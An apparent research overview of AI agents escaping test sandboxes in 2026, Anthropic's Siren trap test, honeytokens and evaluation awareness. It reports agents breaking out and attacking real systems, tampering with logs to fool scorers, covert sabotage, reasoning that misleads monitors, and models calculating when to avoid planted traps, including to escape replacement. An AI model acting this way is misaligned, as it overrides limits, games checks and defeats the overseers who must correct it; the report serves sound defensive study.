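Every Siren scenario has a broken wall by design, so the test can't compare clear rules with an intact one. Faisal goes beyond the results by concluding that clear rules "do more than any wall" and attributing the lesson to Anthropic. According to Infobae, Anthropic itself warns that the measures don't replace fixing the sandbox.

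The rules also make alerts from traps in a working container easier to interpret. An agent that logs in with a planted password may have thought it was allowed to. If its instructions ruled out credentials unrelated to the task, that explanation is less likely, and the alert is stronger evidence that the agent knowingly broke a rule. The reporting tool may also alert the operator to a hole before any agent uses it, which a trap can't do. Honeytokens with inference hooks, which Anthropic proposed the following week, would act only after an agent had read or tried the bait.

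### Why the newer models did better

Anthropic can't fully explain the fall in misaligned use. It had added examples of respecting boundaries to newer models' training material, and similar situations to some of their reinforcement learning. O'Rahilly told Wired that this could be a main reason for the improvement, according to ETV Bharat. Mythos 5.2's use of outside resources did decline during its reinforcement learning, but Anthropic says the training aimed at boundaries isn't enough to account for that model's result.

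Intelligence is probably not the main reason some models resist the bait better, although ETV Bharat also raises the possibility that smarter models do so because they think the choice through before acting. Haiku 5.5 comes from Anthropic's family of smaller models, yet it misused the bait far less often than Mythos 5 did.

A less comfortable explanation is that the newer models behaved better because they recognised the test. In 67 per cent of scenarios, Sonnet 5.5 raised the possibility in its reasoning that it was being tested. The four recent models did so in 43 to 67 per cent of scenarios, compared with 29 and 36 per cent for the two older ones. The researchers don't know whether suspicion made the newer models more cautious or whether the same training produced both the suspicion and the caution.

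The published rates allow a rough check of this explanation. The check assumes, in the explanation's favour, that a model never misuses the bait when it voices suspicion. Mythos 5 voiced suspicion in at least 29 per cent of scenarios, so all its misuse would fall in the remaining 71 per cent or fewer, at a rate of at least 36 per cent. If a newer model misused the bait at that same rate when it voiced no suspicion, but voiced suspicion in 67 per cent of scenarios, it would still misuse the bait in about 12 per cent of all scenarios (36 per cent of the remaining third), whereas the recent models did so in 1.6 per cent at most.

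Voiced suspicion alone therefore can't explain most of the improvement. But a model may suspect a test without writing it down. If the newer models suspected a test in nearly every scenario and mentioned it in only half to two thirds of them, suspicion could still account for the whole difference.

O'Rahilly, however, said that other experiments at Anthropic unexpectedly suggested Claude may keep to its limits better when it believes a situation is real, according to *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты*. If so, a model that recognized Siren as a test might have behaved worse there than it would in real work. Siren didn't test this directly, but studies of evaluation awareness in other settings are also relevant.

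### From staged temptation to daily work

Anthropic states that Siren's rates don't estimate how often its models leave their sandboxes in real use. If a company ran ten million agent tasks a week, and one in ten thousand had both an open flaw and something useful beyond it, there would be 1,000 such occasions a week. A model with a misaligned use rate of 1 per cent would misuse what it found about ten times a week, and Mythos 5 about 258 times. If only one task in a million offered such an occasion, the first model would misuse what it found about once every ten weeks, and Mythos 5 about three times a week.

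Nobody has published how common these occasions are. The real rates should be lower than Siren's, because real instructions are less tempting on average and released models run with safeguards that Anthropic switched off for the test. But Siren used a limited set of flaws and tasks, and a model may behave differently when it finds a kind of opening the researchers didn't think of.

The comparison between models is more reliable, since all six faced the same scenarios. But Anthropic built the test, trained the models, decided what counted as a reasonable reading of each task and published the results. It has included Siren results in its models' technical documents since Haiku 5.5 and uses them in release decisions, so it has a commercial interest in low numbers. It published a rate of 25.8 per cent for one model, which counts in its favour, though that figure also makes the newer models look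 better by comparison.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani write that Anthropic now runs Siren on new models before deployment to help decide which behaviours to address. If developers keep correcting the behaviours they find this way, later models may learn to behave well in scenarios like Siren's without becoming more careful elsewhere. An outside group could check for this by building sandboxes, tasks and bait that Anthropic has never seen. Siren's published results cover only Claude, so the group could also test other companies' models, as SandboxEscapeBench does.

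Mythos 5, which had the highest rate of misaligned use among the six models tested, was also one of three models behind the real-world intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The match is suggestive, but Siren's results don't include Opus 4.7, which was also involved. A configuration mistake had given the models internet access, and Anthropic maintains that none of them deliberately tried to escape.

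## How were the AI breakouts of 2026 noticed, and would traps have caught them sooner?

AI agents left their containers several times in 2026, either by breaking through a barrier or by using an opening that nobody had noticed. In the worst cases, they entered real companies' systems. No company reported discovering an escape through a planted trap. Companies learned of the escapes from alarms about something else, searches of old records and, in one test, an email the model sent.

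The times in the table run from the first known crossing to when someone noticed. For Hugging Face, they start at the first theft of its data.

| Case | Boundary | How it came to light | Time until someone noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, May to early July | Broken through | A team saw forbidden internet access; later a network scan and a server failure set off alarms | Almost at once for the internet access; nine days for the takeover of a server |
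| OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face, July | Broken through | Hugging Face's own detection; at OpenAI, an alarm about other activity | Less than five days at Hugging Face; eleven and a half at OpenAI |
| Three Claude incidents, from April | Open by mistake | Anthropic searched old test records | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January | Open by mistake | Anthropic was gathering records for outside investigators | About seven months |
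| Claude Mythos 5, tested by AISI | None, since internet access was deliberate | AISI reported it on 4 August | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, told to escape | Broken through on instruction | The researcher received an email | – |
| OpenAI agent in a training run, 20 September | Network filter bypassed | OpenAI stopped the run | At most five days |

A check before the run should catch a container that is open by mistake, but it might find nothing wrong with one that an agent later breaks through, because that container was closed when the run began.

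### Broken through: OpenAI and Hugging Face

The most serious case began during a routine OpenAI test of the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit software flaws. The containers had no direct internet connection, but agents could fetch software through the Artifactory package server. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents used a previously unknown flaw in that server to reach the internet from 8 July. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks, and between 11 and 13 July they took control of parts of its production systems and copied private data.

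Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to sort its security alerts, and several signals together pointed to a break-in. It published this account on 16 July without knowing whose model had attacked it. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or one every 22 seconds on average.

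OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring software reported unusual account activity around the package server. The activity came from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure and had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

During the investigation, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to replace them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this is how OpenAI found out that it was responsible. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the connection on 21 July.

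If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, the company might have heard about its part in the attack from the victim, Hugging Face, which had already come across the name of OpenAI's package server in its investigation.

### Alarms that did not stop the agents

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier warning signs or failed to act on them.

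On 8 May, an agent tried to reach the internet through the package server because its task depended on files it couldn't get. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and at about that time an OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access. On 27 June, monitoring software flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other machines. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

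The package server failed on 4 July under the load from the agents' activity. The next day, responders found signs that someone had gained administrator control of it. Agents had done this on 26 June. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it knew about and removed a password that many runs had shared. Its cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

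Bostrom had warned that a tripwire adds no safety if managers restart the system after only a superficial change. OpenAI's repairs were more than superficial, but the reset was incomplete. The research model had done some of its training while the message board and the internet route existed, and rebuilding a server can't remove what a model has learned. Its agents soon built a new board in a different form. On 19 July, agents running on another model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the server's storage, and used them to regain administrator rights. This case closely fits Babcock and colleagues' 2016 warning about information that survives between tests.

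Responders were also slow to act on the final alarm, compared with the agents. It went off at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. A honeytoken that went off at 12:03 would have been followed by the same delay of five and a half hours.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers six days of work at OpenAI's premises for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research. In a summary of the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and that they tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to make the test's scorer accept their cheats. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool-use records changed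 the logs its graders and monitors read, and it saw little sign that agents were trying to mislead human reviewers.

### Open by mistake: the Claude incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access. By the next day, it had found three incidents across six runs.

All of them happened in environments built by Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models for security risks. Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open.

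In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, so it attacked a real company of the same name and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Irregular had believed that no real company had that name, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. In another run, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

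The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the time of its disclosure had not noticed anything. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, but the removal didn't lead anyone back to the test that had produced the package.

Anthropic's first search also missed a set of runs that had internet access. In August, while gathering records for METR, the company found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then ran an automatic filter over roughly 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found no further case of similar severity.

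These delays occurred because Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most tests it reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. The runs in the four incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even an alarm that took an hour to arrive could have come before most of that work was done.

The open connections affected other models besides Claude. CyberScoop lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among the models in Irregular's tests and quotes the contractor's admission that internet access was "unintentionally made available".

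### Real systems taken for part of the exercise

Some of the models wrote that the companies they were attacking were not real. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package would be wrong if it were on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise its connections' security certificates and because the year on the computers was 2026. When automated scanners installed the package, it assumed they were part of the exercise.

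The research model tested its surroundings for a long time and concluded it had been given a copy of the whole internet. It stopped when it realised a computer it had broken into was unrelated to the exercise. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the task because it was reachable and the names matched.

Anthropic at first described these incidents as mostly sincere mistakes. It later withdrew that explanation, saying it had been too confident in inferring the models' beliefs from what they wrote. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of doing harm but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, recklessness and the faulty test environment.

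A model's false account of its situation can also mislead the software that monitors it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the finished Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the run as having no real consequences. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

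Auto mode, the filter that checks each command, would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's. Anthropic suspects the filter let the research model through because the run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the filter's instructions permit. A planted key or a test connection does not depend on whether a run looks like an exercise.

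### Which traps would have fired?

The judgements in this part about whether the agents would have touched a trap in their path are inferences from published accounts of what the agents did.

| Case | Planted credential | Decoy service | Internet probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, May to July | Probably | Very probably | Probably not |
| Four Claude incidents | Little use in a hacking test | In one incident, on a domain the testers owned | Almost certainly |
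| Mythos 5 at AISI | Unlikely | Unlikely | No |
| Mythos Preview | Possibly, outside the container | Possibly, outside the container | Probably not |
| OpenAI agent, 20 September | Unlikely | Unlikely | Only if it tried the same route |

The four Claude incidents are the easiest to judge. If a small program had tried to contact an outside address before the exercise began, it would have reached it, and the operator could have cancelled the run. This probe would have had to run on every machine in the exercise, because some of the open connections may have been on machines that Claude reached later. A probe in January might also have prevented the later incidents, if it had led Irregular to check its other environments.

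A planted credential would have helped little there. Claude's assignment was to find credentials and break into computers, so permitted work would have set off the trap constantly. The bait would have to be something that no hacking exercise requires. Mythos 5 tried to use credentials for online payment services to buy a phone number, so a fake payment account might have caught it.

A decoy service would have helped in the Opus 4.7 runs if Irregular had owned the domain name of its fictional company, because an agent that went onto the internet looking for the target would have reached the decoy. Trying to register the name would also have revealed that it already belonged to someone. But a few decoys on the public internet would probably not have been among the research model's 9,000 targets.

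The probe that would have worked well at Irregular could have falsely reassured OpenAI. After OpenAI rebuilt the package server on 6 July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. A probe that used those routes would have indicated that the container was sealed, but agents found another way out less than two days later.

Bait had a better chance, because the scan that set off the alarm on 27 June would very probably have touched any decoy machine within its range. However, the ordinary monitoring software caught that scan, and the responders correctly identified its source. A decoy would have given them a second alert about something they had already decided to tolerate.

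A trap would have been more useful between 8 and 11 July, when OpenAI had not linked any alarm to the agents. On 8 July, agents were trying to fetch material related to their tests through the package server. A fake folder of ExploitGym solutions on that server would probably have attracted them about three days before they first took data from Hugging Face. The alert might still have looked minor to OpenAI, because it considers cheating common in tests and training.

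On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their container. A credential planted there would have provided stronger evidence, because no permitted work took an agent there. These agents collected credentials wherever they found them and shared them on the message board, where one posted 14 Hugging Face logins for others to use. So some agent would probably have tried a fake key about two days before the first theft.

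The choice of bait depends on what the agents were trying to do, and the investigations emphasize different aims. OpenAI and Hugging Face describe agents looking for solutions. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents had a cheat for every ExploitGym task within four hours and then spent days working on how to get the scorer to accept it. If that was their main aim, fake internal documentation for the scorer might have attracted more of them than fake answers. A builder who didn't know the agents' main aim could plant both.

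OpenAI's data also suggest that such bait would be most productive in containers with hard tasks, so these need the most traps. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also took part in the board more often when they had more room to reason. Agents are most likely to search for another way when they have an impossible task and plenty of time.

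A trap probably would not have helped when AISI tested Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given the model access to the live internet, where it then took unauthorised actions. A probe would only have confirmed that the connection worked, and decoys could not have covered every real system the model might misuse. The test needed a monitor that compared each action with a list of permitted targets.

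The Mythos Preview test is unusual because the escaped model messaged the researcher. An agent avoiding detection would not do that. A honeytoken just outside the container would have recorded the escape whether or not the model reported it, but it probably would not have prevented the model from publishing details of the escape unless the alert had stopped the run first.

The Press Trust of India reported in September that an OpenAI agent in a training run had got past a filter on network name lookups and asked an outside chatbot a question. An ordinary test connection would probably have shown the filter to be working. The agent didn't need a password or an internal database, so it could easily have missed a fake one planted as bait. Monitoring the name lookups would have been a better way to detect the escape.

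Across all these cases, a test connection before the run is the trap with the clearest benefit. It is also the simplest, involves no deception, and would have addressed all four Claude incidents. Planted credentials might have gained OpenAI two days, but only if the alert had stopped the runs, which the earlier alerts did not do.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems, along with automated probes that regularly test whether controls still work. It doesn't describe the tripwires or give figures for how well they perform. It is also installing more sensors on the host computers and has prohibited high-risk runs from reaching the internet, whether directly or through another service.

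The change in how OpenAI responds to alerts may matter more. OpenAI wants its monitors of models' written reasoning to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The responders to the 27 June alarm knew it was genuine, so under this rule they should have stopped the run, provided that OpenAI had classed the alarm as severe enough. OpenAI is also building a way to end test runs automatically if nobody answers the page.

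OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. This is plausible, since OpenAI says its models reason very openly about deceiving graders. But OpenAI improved its detection of this behaviour with hindsight, and Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 shows how a model's reasoning can mislead such a monitor.

Anthropic paused its external cyber tests while it added defences, including the classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen. When it replayed the incidents, it found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but it had built them after the incidents with such behaviour in mind. Anthropic now also monitors high-risk training with a similar classifier, modified to avoid rewarding the model for evading it.

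It has also asked outside testers to verify that the container is sealed before every evaluation. Before the first run, they should have the model look for ways out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and tell it to stop and report if it finds one. They should check that each task has a solution, which would remove one of the main reasons agents look elsewhere. Instructions should forbid internet access instead of saying there is none. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if the network settings are wrong, and it gives an agent that finds a connection no reason to think the connection is fake.

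Anthropic now also tests models on simulated versions of the incidents before releasing them. In a simulated hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor was trying to provoke such behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test. The two newer models took harmful actions only in runs where their output correctly described the environment as simulated.

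## Can an AI recognise a trap and avoid it?

An AI that leaves a trap alone may have had no use for the bait, or it may have recognised the bait as a decoy. To recognise a decoy, the AI needs a clue, such as identifying marks on it, an implausible situation around it, or knowledge of such traps from training data or earlier runs.

### What gives a trap away

Honeypot builders have long struggled with features that give a decoy away. Popular honeypot software sets up much the same decoy for every user, so an intruder who has studied one copy can recognise others. Hosted services share this weakness. For example, people have catalogued fingerprints that identify Thinkst's tokens. *SoK* (Bridges, Muñoz and Henriksson, 2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, classifies the ways of detecting a honeypot and considers which of them a language model could counter by simulating a computer's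 replies.

AI agents can use clues about honeypots if someone supplies them. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the AI models behind cyberattacks, cites results for Rouxii, an AI agent that searches systems for weaknesses. Rouxii identified open-source honeypots in 97 per cent of cases when its prompt contained specific clues, and in 19 per cent without them. The red-teamers in the Tularosa experiment received only a vague warning, and it slowed them down. *Rouxii* (2026), the paper on the agent, therefore raises the question of how well deception works against an attacker equipped to recognise it.

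The 97 per cent figure applies to honeypots whose code is public, and a builder's own decoy would probably be harder to identify. Recognition also helps an attacker only if the agent seldom mistakes real machines for decoys, because an agent that labelled every machine a honeypot would avoid its real targets too.

Some decoys, such as Tracebit's context bombs, contain text meant for an AI, and *Say Shibboleth* notes that developers increasingly train models to resist such text. A model that has learned to spot planted instructions may also recognise the decoys that contain them. *Optional Traps* (2026), a study of decoy credentials, uses ordinary fake assets and a canary credential instead of hidden instructions, so that the defence doesn't depend on how a particular model reacts to prompts.

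A decoy can look suspicious because of where and when it appears, even if its contents are flawless. For example, an agent repairing a date error might find a file called "master-passwords" in an otherwise empty folder, just as its task turns out to need a password. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent replies from tools, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour. A setting that fooled one generation of models may therefore look artificial to the next.

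An AI can also know about a trap before it encounters one. Language models learn from public text, including papers on decoys, published tests and forum threads about catching escaped AIs. The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested because a research question was unusually specific. It considered published tests by name, correctly identified this one as BrowseComp, then found the encrypted answer key and decrypted it. Meta's model Muse Spark named the organisations testing it and called their scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 overview.

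An agent may learn enough from the container itself to recognise a trap. UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes running an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute, inferred who a human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Agents that share storage can also leave notes for later agents, as OpenAI's agents did on the company's package server. Such notes could list keys that turned out to be fake.

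### Telling tests from real work

Researchers have mostly measured whether models can recognise tests in general, rather than planted keys or decoy servers. The results still matter for traps, because a model that knows it is being tested has good reason to suspect any bait it finds.

Early results suggested that AI models can often recognise tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 experiment in which nine models judged whether 1,000 transcripts came from tests or real use, with about half from each. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work, close to the human reviewers' 0.996. However, all the models labelled too many transcripts as tests. The models and tests in this experiment are now old.

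*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. The researchers studied Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, while another copy of Sonnet 4.5 simulated the users and every tool's output. The researchers started with Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing program, but it often produced suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake replies, so they rebuilt the setting to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

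To check whether the new setting was convincing, the researchers collected records of AISI staff using Claude Code for real work. A language model summarised each record as a task, and the models under study then did the same tasks in the simulation. Because the tasks matched, a model would have to rely mostly on differences in the environment to tell the transcripts apart. The researchers showed a model one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was more likely to be a test. They also loaded single transcripts into a model's context, as if it had just had that conversation, and asked the model whether it had been in a test.

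GPT-5 took no part in these comparisons. Most of the three Claude models did worse than chance, but the best, Opus 4.5, picked the simulated transcript 62 per cent of the time. In a separate comparison, Sonnet 4.5 judged the original Petri setting the more test-like of the two in 74 per cent of cases.

The rebuilt setting was less convincing when the task gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research. All three models still found these scenarios more test-like than real work, often because the situation was sensitive and the stakes were high. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* concludes that safety-relevant scenarios remain "somewhat recognisable". No model sabotaged the research, but Souly and colleagues accept that a model might do so only when confident that nobody would catch it.

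The 62 per cent may also understate what models can do. The prompts didn't list ways of telling a test from real use, and the Rouxii result shows how much such hints can help. A model hiding its ability would also score near chance.

These results are more encouraging for traps in working containers than for staged temptations. An agent in a working container has a real task in a real environment, so only the decoy can look wrong. A staged temptation is invented throughout, including the agent's reason to want the bait, so any part of it can look wrong.

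The researchers also counted how often models raised the possibility of a test unprompted. When the models reasoned before acting, Sonnet 4.5 raised it in 36.3 per cent of cases and Opus 4.5 in 17.1 per cent. GPT-5 never did, but AISI couldn't read its reasoning. A model that mentions a test hasn't necessarily concluded that it is in one, and models often went on to treat the situation as real.

Training can make such suspicion more common even when it contains no traps. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) re-examines a training run that OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research first described in 2025. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the skills of OpenAI's o3 model before any safety training, and none of its tasks were about alignment. During the run, the share of alignment tests in which the model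 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

The model also did more *metagaming*, the researchers' term for reasoning about how someone might grade or watch it, even in tests where its reasoning didn't get longer. A likely explanation is that guessing what a grader checks helps a model earn rewards on many kinds of task. If so, developers can't prevent trap-spotting just by keeping traps out of training.

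Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models that outside researchers can inspect. Three measures didn't reliably match: the models' internal signal of being in a test, what they wrote about it, and how they behaved when researchers adjusted that signal. In the Olmo family of models, the signal was present before any training as an assistant.

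Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, cited Claude Opus 4.6's strong awareness of tests as one reason it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment, according to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

### How suspicion changes behaviour

A model may suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it did before. The best way to find out whether suspicion affects its behaviour is to vary the level of suspicion while keeping everything else the same.

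In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research edited models' written reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, covert misconduct, such as lying or secretly breaking rules, became more common when they removed remarks about being in a test and less common when they added them.

Anthropic found features in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that seemed to represent fake or suspicious content, and these had grown stronger during training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that suppressing such features made the model mention tests much less and, in some cases, misbehave more. Even with these features suppressed, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests could explain only part of its improvement.

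*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that strengthening the internal signal for test awareness in a 49-billion-parameter Llama model cut its self-preservation score from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent, while suppressing the signal left the score almost unchanged. This suggests that test awareness wasn't lowering the score in the original test. However, the model had used words that indicate awareness in only 0.8 per cent of cases, so there may have been little awareness to suppress.

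Researchers can also tell a model whether anyone is watching. Entrevue's *Artificial Intelligence* summarises a preprint from November 2026 in which Indian researchers did this with ten models, including older ones such as GPT-4o mini. How often the models followed instructions differed between the two conditions by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. The models were choosing between predefined answers to moral dilemmas, which is a very different task from running commands in a container.

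Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (roughly, "OpenAI admitted that its AI models detect when it is evaluating them"), a 2026 Infobae article, describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI. They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations from real coding work. All six models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They also voiced suspicion in 57 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in real use.

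The models' guesses about the purpose of the test help explain the gap. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for an attack. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match the test cases to real ones.

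Elsewhere, suspicion made no clear difference. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed models in a simulated AI company that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in seven of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion of a test and in four of the other eight. With so few runs, the difference of 8 percentage points has a margin of error of more than 40 points.

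Only one of the other 11 models sabotaged the experiment covertly, and only once in 20 runs. Gemini, which did so far more often than any other model, also suspected a test most often. Lynch and colleagues can't rule out that Gemini did both because it recognised the scenario as artificial.

The results conflict less than they first appear to. A model that suspects a test of its honesty has a reason to behave well. If it thinks it is in a hacking exercise, it may believe that breaking in is its assignment, and if it thinks nothing around it is real, it may believe that it can't harm anyone. The Claude models that mistook real companies' systems for part of an exercise mostly kept attacking them. O'Rahilly's remark that Claude may keep to its limits better when it believes a situation is real also fits this explanation.

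The newer models in Siren often voiced suspicion, so it would help to know what they thought Siren was testing. Anthropic could also suppress the suspicion, as it did with Sonnet 4.5, and rerun the same scenarios.

### When the fear of traps is enough

A trap can affect an AI that never touches it. Suppose an AI has a goal that its developers would oppose, and it finds an opening in its container. If the opening is real, going through gains the AI an amount *G*. If it is a trap, the AI loses an amount *L*, for example because its developers shut it down or retrain it. If *p* is the probability of a trap, going through is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average. Staying put is worth nothing, so the AI acts only if

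*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If an AI would lose four times as much from being caught as it would gain from escaping, it stays inside whenever it estimates the chance of a trap at 20 per cent or more. The builder cannot tell this AI from one that has no goal of escaping, because it sets off no more alarms.

Now suppose the AI can inspect openings first. Half of them are traps, and it judges traps and real openings correctly 90 per cent of the time. Out of 100 openings, it accepts 45 of the 50 real ones and five of the 50 traps. Only 10 per cent of those it accepts are traps, so it goes through all of them. With perfect judgement, traps would neither catch it nor deter it from using any real opening.

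With weaker judgement, it would be no better off than if it couldn't inspect the openings at all. If it were right 70 per cent of the time, it would judge 35 real openings and 15 traps to be real. Any opening it judged real would have a 30 per cent chance of being a trap, so it would still stay put. The table shows how accurate its judgement has to be before it acts.

| Loss compared with gain | Acts if the chance of a trap is below | Accuracy needed if half of openings are traps | Accuracy needed if nine in ten are traps |
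|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the gain | 80% | None | 69% |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | Anything above 50% | 90% |
| Four times the gain | 20% | 80% | 97.3% |
| Nine times the gain | 10% | 90% | 98.8% |

A builder can therefore compensate for imperfect decoys by planting more of them. If one run in 10,000 contains a real opening, planting traps in nine of the others makes 90% of the openings traps. This deters the AI only if it believes traps are that common. Its belief might come from published policies or from experience, but the builder can't observe it directly.

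Traps are a weaker deterrent when the AI also expects to lose something by staying put. If it believes that its developers will soon replace it, and *C* is the loss it expects from that, the limit rises to (*G* + *C*) / (*G* + *L*). When *L* is four times *G* and *C* is twice *G*, the AI would act whenever it put the chance of a trap below 60 per cent.

Current models don't necessarily weigh gains and losses this way, and in most of the known breakouts they were trying to finish a task or satisfy a scorer. But some similar reasoning appears in transcripts from Schoen and Nitishinskaya. In one, a model told not to use code considered whether anyone could tell if it did, concluded that its tool calls would show it, and decided to obey. In another, the model considered lying because nobody seemed able to check, then raised the possibility of a hidden evaluation.

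In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that cancelling the experiment would alert the team, so it quietly replaced a file instead. The risk of setting off an alarm can lead an AI to try another method rather than give up, particularly if it knows which methods would trigger one.

A post by Redwood Research applies similar reasoning to safety tests in general. If models can often detect an audit and hide their misalignment during it, audits shouldn't be expected to catch even a coherently misaligned model. The post proposes measuring these abilities directly to decide how much to trust an audit. For a container, that would mean asking a model to tell planted openings from real ones before relying on the planted ones.

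### Training on caught cases

When a trap catches a model misbehaving, its developers naturally want to train the behaviour out of it, but that training may teach the model to spot traps instead.

Suppose a model has used a planted administrator password in 200 runs. The developers turn these runs into training exercises and reward the model for leaving the password alone. The model could learn never to use a password it hasn't been given, or it could learn to avoid only passwords that look planted. Every password in the exercises is planted, so both habits earn the full reward, and the developers can't tell from the scores which one the model has learned.

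The rest of the model's training may teach it to avoid only the traps. If using a forbidden shortcut in ordinary tasks sometimes goes unnoticed and raises its score, a model that avoids only planted passwords will score higher overall than one that avoids every forbidden shortcut, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores higher.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a version of this risk in which developers turn the misconduct they catch in real use into tests, then repeatedly adjust the model to improve its scores. This could favour models that misbehave only when they correctly judge that nobody will notice. Alignment training might also correct a model's idea of what graders want without removing its habit of reasoning about them.

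Their figures for o3 compare a late stage of its skills training with the released model, which had also had alignment training.

| Test | Runs with metagaming, before and after | Runs with misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A coding task that can't be solved | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| A quiz where a high score has unwelcome consequences | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
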